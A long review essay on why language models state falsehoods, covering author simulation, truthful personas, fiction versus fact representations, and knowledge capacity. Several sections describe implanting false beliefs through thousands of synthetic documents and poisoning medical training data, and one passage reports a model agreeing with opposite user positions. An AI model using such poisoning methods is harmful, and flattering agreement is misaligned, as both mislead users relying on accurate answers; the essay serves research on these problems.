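Genre and authorship are among the hidden properties of a document that help to predict its text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model infers, roughly and incompletely, the beliefs and goals of the person likely to have written the text so far, and continues the text to match. After the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a good prediction depends on what else somebody with that belief would say. On this view, a model can produce coherent text even if its training documents contradict one another, because most individual documents are fairly consistent.

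Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with nothing to identify the author, and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. These are close to the proportions in the training data. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state partway through an article, identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, 89% of the output fitted that type.

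In this case, the model did not blend the incompatible sources it was trained on. But the encyclopedia is much easier than real text, because its authors only list their beliefs and every proposition is a clue to which type of author is writing.

For evidence from real text, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who created it, found that a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time after an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt containing conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the test questions, so the model must already have been able to produce some of the right answers, and the prompt affected whether it did. But simulating a better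 author only partly solved the problem, since 42% of the answers were still untruthful with the Professor Smith prompt.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) develop this into a hypothesis about truth in general. No single author is right about everything, but authors who are reliable about medicine may write like authors who are reliable about history, for example in a formal style. If so, a model can group them into a "truthful persona" and apply it to new subjects.

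Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers the network computes as it reads a question. The probe predicted, before Alpaca began its answer, whether the answer would be truthful. Its score peaked at about 65%, where 100% is perfect, which is better than random guessing but far from reliable.

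They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, according to the automatic judge. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not help. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the model towards a truthful persona it had already learned.

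Some of the gain could come from the model just learning to say "no" more often. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. They also tested the fine-tuned models on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, where the training carried over more clearly when it made the model worse. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered the score from 54% to 31%, while truthful fine-tuning raised it only to 59%, a change well within the margin of error.

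In a separate experiment, they trained small models from scratch on equations attributed to different "agents". Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. When the training data contained a consistent group of truthful agents, the models correctly extended a truthful agent's behaviour to an operator they had never seen that agent use. When agents were truthful about different operators, with little overlap, the models tended to give false answers even for the most truthful new agents. For those agents, the closest match in the training data used the false meaning of the operator being tested.

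Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from a model's internal state, whichever kind of agent the equation belonged to. This suggests the model computes both and then selects one. If larger models work the same way, training them to be more truthful could work partly by changing which answer they select. But each equation began with a token naming its agent, whereas a model reading real text has to infer the author from the writing.

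It is also unclear which features of real text define the persona. A model might associate formal prose with truth, in which case it would treat a confident hoax in the style of a journal article as true. Ravfogel and colleagues remove that possibility by using sentences that differ only in whether they are true. They had Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the probability of the right answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

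In these cases the model had learned the right answer, but the surrounding text led it to give a wrong one. This is much closer to a genre error than to the problem of Marsh's birthplace. So a false statement early in a conversation can make later answers less accurate, whatever the corpus contained.

For a model to learn this pattern from ordinary text, false statements have to cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering in 2,913 articles whose events are labeled by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence about whether lies and mistakes cluster, because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, an article that correctly reports that peace talks did not take place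 contains a "false" event but no false claim.

The author-simulation view explains well how a model chooses between a true answer and a false one when its corpus contains both. Joshi and colleagues limit their hypothesis to falsehoods of this kind and explicitly exclude fabrications. A model that simulates a careful encyclopedia writer still has no source for Marsh's birthplace. At best, the simulation might make the model more likely to leave the birthplace out.

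### How models represent statements about fiction

Novelists don't fit neatly into this scheme because they are neither truthful nor untruthful in the relevant sense. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories but not in the real London. A model with a single internal marker for truth would have to classify the sentence as either true or false.

Recent work suggests that models have more than one such marker. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type performed poorly on others, but a probe trained on all five performed well. The paper concludes that models have some internal directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in a particular domain. Shifting a model's internal state along the domain-specific directions changed its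 output more effectively than shifting it along the general ones. A model could therefore represent "true in the story" partly separately from "true of the world", which it would need to do to discuss a novel without treating it as history.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about things that appear nowhere in the training text as neither true nor false for the model. To write such statements, the researchers invented names by breaking real ones into short runs of letters and recombining the pieces at random, weighted by how often one follows another. The invented names look real but refer to nothing, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago."

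Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used statements of this kind to compare famous fiction with newly invented material. They tested 21 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. One fictional statement placed Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean, and one invented statement was "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They put 100 statements of one kind in front of a true statement, then asked the model whether the last statement was true, false or neither. They counted how often a model that had called the statement true without the extra text no longer did so.

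Both kinds of text made models withdraw correct judgements, but invented names had a larger effect. The figures are the median share of correct judgements withdrawn, and each range covers two versions of the material.

| Text before the question | True statements about cities | True definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | 17–27% | 29–34% |
| Newly invented names | 51–53% | 49–67% |

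Familiar fiction caused the models less trouble than names they had never seen, which is the opposite of what one might expect if models tended to mistake the fiction they read for fact. One plausible reason is that the corpus contains many reviews, encyclopedia articles and other texts that identify famous fiction as fiction, but none about a newly invented city. Dies and colleagues caution that they could only estimate how familiar each statement was, and that familiarity may go along with other differences. Part of the effect may also simply be that a hundred lines of nonsense names make "neither true nor false" look like the expected answer to whatever comes next.

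Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test on the models' internal states. They retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then measured what share of factually true statements it stopped recognising. The median was below 8% in every domain and below 2% for cities. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the prompt test, because retraining a probe is a different intervention from adding text to a prompt. Still, the results suggest that a model can keep true statements internally distinct from fictional and invented ones even when its answers change.

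### Asking a model what is real

Early attempts to test models by asking them directly gave poor results. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, tested nine models available in late 2023, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, on 885 statements ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and fiction. They asked about each statement in several ways, such as "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?", and checked whether the answers agreed. In separate prompts, they also told the model that they believed or disbelieved a statement.

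Only two models, zephyr-7b-alpha and GPT-4 Turbo, gave a fairly consistent picture of the world. GPT-3 agreed both with users who said affirmative action was necessary and with users who said it wasn't. That looks more like a tendency to agree with the user than confusion between fact and fiction.

Khatun and Brown also asked four of the models for stories in which a given statement was true. The stories built on fictional statements all followed the same pattern, in which unicorns, for example, don't exist until someone goes into the jungle and finds one. Khatun and Brown take this similarity as a sign that the models lacked a stable view of the world. It could equally suggest that they had one, since every story started from the real world, where there are no unicorns. These models are now about three years old, and their results are no guide to current models.

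A more recent test gives a much better picture, although it covers only one small model, Qwen3-8B. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave the model prompts such as "Is Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They paired each fictional item with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. A second set of 24 pairs matched real things with ones the researchers had invented, such as olivine with the mineral "orrenite".

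Their score, reality separation, is the average probability of "real" for the real items minus the average for the fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that couldn't tell the two apart would score 0. The table also gives results for two kinds of further training.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, invented things | Probability that invented things are real |
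|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.8% |
| Trained on documents asserting one false claim | 0.925 | 0.620 | 34.3% |
| Trained on many false claims, each stated in a tag before the document | 0.985 | 0.842 | 11.6% |

The original model almost never mistook an invented thing for a real one. Its score on that set fell short of 1 mainly because it gave the real items, which include some obscure ones such as the spice asafoetida, an average probability of only 94.6% of being real. If novels had taught the model that invented things are real, we would expect its errors on this test to be mostly invented things rated as real.

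The second row shows that training can damage this ability. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of the model, each on about 10,000 documents written to implant one false claim. On average across the copies, the probability that invented things were real rose from under 1% to about 34%, even though the documents were not about the test items. The probability rose much less for famous fiction.

Those documents were written as news articles, textbook passages and similar factual texts to make a model accept the claim. An editing step removed any hedging and any hint of the true version. Novels usually give readers and models some indication that their contents are invented, but these documents were designed to give none. The result is therefore evidence that falsehoods presented as fact can weaken a model's sense of what exists, but not that novels do.

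Marking the documents may help. In the third row, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with a tag before each document stating its claim, and separation fell only to 0.842. Like a source label, the tag gives the model something to attach the claim to other than the world at large. But the training also included ordinary instructions, answered by the original model, to preserve its normal behaviour, and these may also have limited the fall in separation.

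Asking "real or fictional?" makes the test easier than ordinary use, because it suggests to the model that the thing might not exist. Most users who ask about a made-up concept don't do that. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested models with prompts that treat such concepts as real. They had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about imaginary concepts in 17 academic subjects and mark one of the four choices as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". They then put the questions to every model in a fresh session. Some models often declined to answer, and Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the questions.

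No choice was really correct, so random guessing should have matched the marked answer 25% of the time. When the models answered instead of declining, they matched it 54% of the time. In another version, the model writing the question first made up a textbook paragraph about the concept and based the question on it. The models answering the question never saw the paragraph, but they rarely declined, and 86% of their answers matched the marked one.

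Some of this agreement came from clues in the wording. In the paragraph-based questions, for example, the marked answer was often the longest. But always choosing the longest answer would not have reached 86%, and three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. Zhou and colleagues found no simple rule that explained the scores.

They also tested whether the models could tell that the concepts were imaginary. When shown one of the made-up paragraphs and asked whether the concept was real, a model often answered correctly that it wasn't. But when the questions included a fifth choice saying that the concept did not exist, models chose it much less often for the paragraph-based questions. Models that could recognise an invention when asked did not reliably avoid answering questions about it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap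 may have changed since.

The agreement probably comes from pretraining. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B scored about as well before instruction tuning as after. Zhou and colleagues suspect the pretraining corpus is the cause, but they couldn't test this because many developers don't publish their training data. One possibility that fits the timing is that newer corpora contain a lot of text written by chatbots, which could lead different models to invent things in the same ways.

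Novels are a less likely source. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about imaginary short stories. The models matched the marked answer 54% of the time without a written story and 58% with one, compared with 86% for imaginary textbook concepts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because details in a story are harder to guess than the properties of a concept. But a model could learn what a plausible law of physics sounds like from real textbooks, just as it could learn plausible birthplaces for Ellen Marsh from real biographies.

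## When invented or false content is recalled as fact

A model that names a birthplace for Ellen Marsh is making it up. Models repeat other falsehoods from their training data, and some of those began as fiction.

A fan wiki might include the sentence "The Battle of Harrow Ford took place in 1312", about a battle in a fantasy series. Training on this sentence makes "1312" slightly more probable after those words, but doesn't record where the change came from. The model can connect the battle with the fantasy series only if it learns that association too.

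A user who asks when the Battle of Harrow Ford took place may not mention the fictional series it comes from. The model could correctly infer that the user wants a factual answer and still produce "1312". An ideal predictor would keep what it learned from fiction out of its predictions for non-fiction, but a real network uses the same weights for both, so some of the fiction can affect its factual answers. Reviews in the training data that call the battle fictional make this error less likely.

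### Answers from stories and superstitions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives some early examples from a test of 817 questions. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his short stories. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", it recommended inviting the suspect in and then staking them.

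Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for answers like these, which are false but which the training text makes probable. They contrast them with mistakes such as GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat more of the text's falsehoods. The results from 2021 fit this prediction. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 gave a plain answer about glass, while the largest version answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

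A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave truthful answers 94% of the time, while GPT-3's best score was 58%. These scores are now out of date, and even in 2021 they did not measure how often models repeated falsehoods in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues discarded any question that GPT-3 consistently got right when they built just over half of the set. Fiction is only one of the 38 categories. Others, such as health, law and conspiracies, mostly concern claims that people make sincerely.

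Even GPT-3's answer about Asimov's laws may not have come from Asimov's stories. Journalists and engineers often mention the Three Laws when they write about real robots, and GPT-3 could have learned the answer from that writing. The question's wording also implies that such rules exist, and a model that answers on that basis has few better-known rules to choose from. To find out whether the stories matter, researchers would have to retrain a model without them while keeping the essays and news reports.

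### Searching the corpus for false answers

Another approach is to collect a model's false statements and look for them in its training text. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks and checked about 150,000 responses automatically. For five tasks, they then examined where a sample of the errors might have come from. In some cases, the model got a fact wrong even though the training text contained the correct one. In others, the text contained the false claim, or a fact that was right in its original context but misleading outside it, and sometimes it contained neither the correct fact nor a source for the error.

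| Task | Errors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Python packages for a program | 25–73 invented packages for each of eight models | 38–72% of the names appeared in the corpus |
| Describing a meeting between two historical figures who could not have met | 100 for each of three models | The two names seldom appeared in the same document |
| Naming the universities that US senators attended | 500, covering six models | The correct university was commonly in the corpus |
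| Simplifying a text | 49 with added terms that could be checked | 65% of the terms appeared in the corpus |
| Summarising a news article | 100 | 83% misread the article and 17% added outside information |

The matches for Python packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that a program can load by name, have little to do with fiction. When Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, they found names that worked only inside one project, belonged to outdated packages, or came from other programming languages. These names were correct where they first appeared and became errors when a model recommended them to someone else. A model could make the same kind of error by recalling an imaginary battle as history. Some of the invented package names, such as "your_module", look like placeholders from tutorials, which are perhaps the closest equivalent to fiction in programming.

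The prompts about historical meetings are a better test of whether models recall fiction as fact. One was about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. If models were taking these meetings from historical novels or time-travel stories, both names should often appear in the same document. They seldom did, so the models probably fabricated most of the meetings. However, the researchers paired people from a list of 400 well-known figures regardless of whether any novelist had written about them meeting. A fairer test would use pairs who do meet in a famous novel or film.

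The corpus often contained the right answer about the senators, so deleting false text might not have helped. When writing summaries, the model had the article in its prompt but usually misread it. OLMo 7B Instruct produced 11 of the 17 errors that added outside information. In a further sample from that model, Ravichander and colleagues checked ten relevant training documents for each added fact they could trace, and found no support for any of those facts.

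We can't calculate from these figures what percentage of hallucinations fiction causes. Ravichander and colleagues did not record whether the matching documents were fictional, and they point out that finding a statement in a corpus does not prove that the statement caused the error. Of the models tested on package names, only OLMo had published training data, so they searched public web collections in place of the Llama and GPT training data. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, none of the five tasks gave evidence that novels are a major source of false answers.

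### How many documents it takes

Researchers can test whether a text causes a false answer by adding it to a model's training and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, using 24 false claims grouped into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
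| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, in forms such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually implanting one claim at a time. Sutradhar and Roger used the same kind of training in the experiment that made Qwen3-8B more likely to rate invented things as real.

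A model might repeat a claim when asked about it directly but not use it in other tasks. To check for this, the researchers also tested models on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. After training a model on the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told models that their recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

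The more plausible claims mostly survived these tests, but the egregious ones tended to fail. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted how well the claim would take hold, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

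Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models typically began to treat a claim as true somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and adding more documents helped instill egregious claims. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones treated the false claims as true at least as readily as the smaller ones.

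Few details from novels appear in thousands of documents, so most are probably too rare to affect a model in this way. The main exceptions are large franchises, whose battles and family trees recur in wikis, reviews and forum posts, but many of those texts identify the material as fiction. Plausibility also matters. Nothing in the corpus contradicts an invented childhood for an obscure real painter, just as nothing contradicts the claim about Indonesia, but a dragon attack on Vienna conflicts with many texts about the city.

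The range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents may not apply to pretraining. Slocum's team trained a finished model on a mixture in which half the documents supported one claim. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, so a model might need more of them, or fewer if it was trained on them before any text that contradicted them.

### Disclaimers and pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling false training documents as false stops a model from believing them. They added a disclaimer to the top of every document. One version said the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and a longer version listed the parts that were false. The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones. When the researchers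 asked the model whether it could trust the documents, it easily identified them as false.

Telling the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction that set out the false claims, called them false, and told the model to act as though they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The change from documents to conversations does not explain the result, because training on conversations with only a disclaimer still implanted the plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

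In Searle's account, a novelist also pretends to assert things, which makes a novel more like these conversations than like a hoax with a disclaimer. If a model treats a novel as a performance, it may learn the story without learning its events as facts. But every conversation began with an explicit instruction to pretend, while a novel has only scattered clues that it is fiction. A fan wiki is closer to the documents with disclaimers, because it states invented facts directly and may note only once that they come from a series. On this evidence, I expect fan wikis to cause more confusion than the novels they describe, although the experiment tested neither.

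The effects inside the network also depended on plausibility. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on subjects it had not seen. The probe identified most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It relied partly on a feature that also responds to "what if" scenarios. The model may therefore store some implausible claims much as it stores hypotheticals, though the researchers warn that the probe could also be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents.

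### Does the source make a difference?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn from clues in their training data about which sources to trust. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random string of letters. Separate training examples defined these aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.

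Each of these definitions began with one of two tags, also random strings. One tag marked reliable definitions, which agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, so someone defined as Cleopatra was a queen. The other marked unreliable definitions, which did not agree with them. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, even though nothing in the later training rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

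The difference disappeared when the tags were unrelated to reliability and grew as they became better indicators of it. When the tags indicated reliability correctly 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true definitions with the usually unreliable one. If this happens with real text, a rare error in a good encyclopedia could influence a model more than a correct statement on a bad forum. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which remains unexplained.

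Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found almost none. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional but believable, or absent. None of these changes affected how strongly the model accepted the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the reduction.

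The two experiments tested different kinds of credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting facts in a prompt, uses the term "presumed credibility" for general assumptions about a source. Slocum's team varied this kind by naming a famous university in some documents, but nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that those documents were more accurate than the rest. Krasheninnikov's tags were random strings, which have no presumed credibility. They became credible only because, over many examples, they predicted which definitions would help the model answer questions.

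The amount of repetition also differed greatly. Krasheninnikov's team defined each alias in a single short statement, while Slocum's team supported each claim with 40,000 documents. If a document from a doubtful source had only 90% of the effect of one from a trusted source, 40,000 doubtful documents would have the same effect as 36,000 trusted ones, which is still far more than a model needs to accept most claims. Slocum's test could therefore miss a real preference for reliable sources.

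A model may also recognise a reliable source without giving it much weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read about the past accuracy of two sources and then chose between their claims. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the more reliable source 99–100% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the sources' histories, the models' choices changed by at most 4 percentage points. Other models were about as good at identifying the better source but were influenced by it much more. The experiment used information in a prompt, not in training data, but it fits the finding that Llama could recognise a disclaimer and still absorb the claim below it.

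Repetition and the lack of a track record both seem able to explain the conflict, and the existing results do not distinguish between them. Researchers could test both in one experiment by first teaching a model that one tag is reliable and another is not, then training it on new claims under each tag, with some claims appearing in one document, some in a hundred and some in ten thousand. If the advantage of the reliable tag shrinks as the number of documents rises, repetition is a large part of the explanation.

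If a source's past reliability does affect how much a model learns from it in pretraining, this should give some protection against fiction. Statements in novels are poor predictors of what appears in encyclopedias and newspapers, so a model could learn to absorb them less. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, and their effect weakened when the model processed more examples between adjustments. Ordinary web text also lacks a consistent tag, which is one reason to add source labels.

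### Invented events and medical falsehoods in web text

*FictionalQA* comes closer to the conditions of pretraining, because invented documents made up only 5% of the training mixture. To build it, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o outline imaginary events and describe them in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They avoided fantasy and science fiction so that the documents would look like ordinary web pages. They then made multiple-choice questions about the events and kept those GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the relevant document.

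After training on the documents, base models from the Llama and Gemma families answered more of these questions correctly, and larger models improved more. Training on ordinary web text alone produced no such improvement. The models never saw the questions in training, so they had learned something from the documents that they could use in another format.

However, accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like and used that to guess. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate this effect from the learning of particular facts. A correct answer about an imaginary event is also not evidence that the model takes the event to be real, since a person can answer questions about a novel correctly without believing the story.

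The form of the documents also mattered. Training on structured lists of the invented facts helped models answer the questions less than training on varied documents did, and it helped least of all the forms, even though the models memorised the lists almost perfectly. Slocum's team likewise found that more varied documents led models to apply a false claim more widely. An invention that appears in novels, reviews and forum posts may therefore be easier for a model to recall in a new setting than one repeated many times in the same words.

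Deliberate misinformation can have an effect at concentrations far below 5%. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce medical errors.

In a corpus of 300 billion tokens, one token in 100,000 comes to 3 million tokens. That is about 6,000 documents of the length that Slocum's team used, which is within their range of 2,000 to 10,000. If the false documents all concern the same few claims, the result is not very surprising. The number of documents that support a claim is probably a better guide to the risk than their share of the corpus.

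The result is also a poor guide to the effect of novels. Creative writing makes up about 1.9% of cleaned web text by Wettig and colleagues' estimate, nearly 2,000 times the share of misinformation in the medical study. But invented details differ from novel to novel. A general may die in 1312 in one and another general in 1740 in the next, so the details rarely reinforce one another, and the text usually signals that it is a story. Medical misinformation tends to repeat a small number of claims and present them as true.

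### Satire that a system reads while answering

Some false answers that people blame on training data have a different cause. When discussing the quality of training data, Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), a news article about the medical study, mentions suggestions that people eat rocks. The best-known example came in May 2024 from Google's AI Overviews, which writes answers from web pages that a search engine has just found. Its advice to eat a small rock every day began as a joke on the satirical site The Onion.

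In a case like this, the search engine puts the page into the prompt, and the model either does not identify it as satire or summarises it anyway. This can happen even if the joke is not in the model's training data. Removing the page from the search results would prevent the error immediately, without retraining, whereas removing satire from the training data would not prevent it and might make it more likely if the model then had fewer examples of satire to learn from. To check whether the error came from search or training, one can ask the same model the same question with search turned off. If it still recommends eating rocks, the advice probably came from its training.

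## How other text competes with facts for a model's memory

Fiction could also make a model less accurate by taking up room in its parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) that facts would otherwise fill, even if the model never treats a story as fact. This could explain hallucination only if fiction displaces more facts than the text that would replace it in the training data, and if the model outputs guesses where facts are missing instead of answers like "I don't know."

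### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity with biographies of invented people. They picked nearly every detail at random, so they knew how much information the biographies contained.

The information in these facts is measured in bits. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a birth city chosen from 200 takes about 7.6 bits and a birth date chosen from 67,200 takes about 16. A university, a degree subject, an employer and a pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

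Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and used their predictions to calculate how many bits of knowledge each had stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The number and width of layers made little difference. The models could also use most of this knowledge. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people in the training data, they could answer questions about the other half.

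At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits. That is enough for about 4.2 million biographies at 47.6 bits each, if we ignore the names. If each fact appears only 100 times, the number drops to 2.1 million.

By the same rule, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives a range of 2 to 4. So even a fairly small model has room for an encyclopedia's facts, but it has to learn them from a corpus that also contains a lot of other text.

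### Adding useless text

To measure the effect of other text, Allen-Zhu and Li made useful biographies one-eighth of the training tokens. The other seven-eighths were drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared in training. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models' capacity for them fell by a factor of up to 20. In the example above, a 20-fold drop would cut 2.1 million biographies to about 105,000.

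The model can't have filled its memory with the people described in the useless text, because it rarely saw any of them twice. Much of the damage was slower learning, which more training partly repaired. Compared with training on 100 appearances of the useful facts and no useless text, the loss shrank to a factor of 3 when the useful facts appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 when they appeared 1,000 times. Compared with 1,000 appearances and no useless text, the remaining loss is about a factor of 2.6.

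When the other seven-eighths of the text described the same 1,000 people over and over, the loss disappeared. The volume of that text hadn't changed, so volume alone is a poor guide to how much other text crowds out facts. The damage came from a constant supply of new details that the model could neither predict nor learn.

### Why a model may learn almost none of the facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, with real web pages in place of the useless biographies. They mixed synthetic biographies with pages from FineWeb-Edu and varied the share of biographies and the model size.

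Recall stayed near zero until biographies passed a threshold share of the training tokens, then rose. A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less, and it improved steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people, recall rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. At a fixed share, recall also stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then jumped. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none of them.

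Gu and colleagues compare this competition for memory to packing a knapsack. Training lowers the average penalty for mispredicting the next token, so a well-trained model with limited room should store whatever lowers that penalty most per bit of memory.

Suppose a birthday takes 16 bits of memory to store and comes up once in every million predictions. Knowing it saves 16 bits of penalty per million predictions, or 1 bit for each bit of memory. Suppose a pattern of punctuation takes 1,000 bits to store but saves a hundredth of a bit on every prediction. That is 10,000 bits per million predictions, or 10 for each bit of memory. The pattern is the better use of memory, and the birthday is worth storing only after the model has learned every pattern that saves more per bit of memory.

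A larger model has already learned the most valuable patterns in web text, so each further bit spent on web text saves less. Gu and colleagues show that a fact becomes worth storing when its frequency in the corpus exceeds a threshold:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α + 1)

M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments, every biography appeared equally often, so all of them crossed the threshold at about the same point, which explains the jump. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency gave 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

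Real facts differ in frequency, so each should have its own threshold, rather than all being learned in one jump. Gu and colleagues tested this with questions about Wikipedia subjects, using page views as a rough estimate of how often a fact appears in training data. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models generally answered accurately about less popular subjects than smaller ones did.

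The theory also implies that a model can learn more facts if developers remove some from its training data. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies, without reducing the biographies' share of training tokens, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. Some facts can therefore keep a model from learning others, even when no fiction or error is involved.

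### Does fiction crowd out facts?

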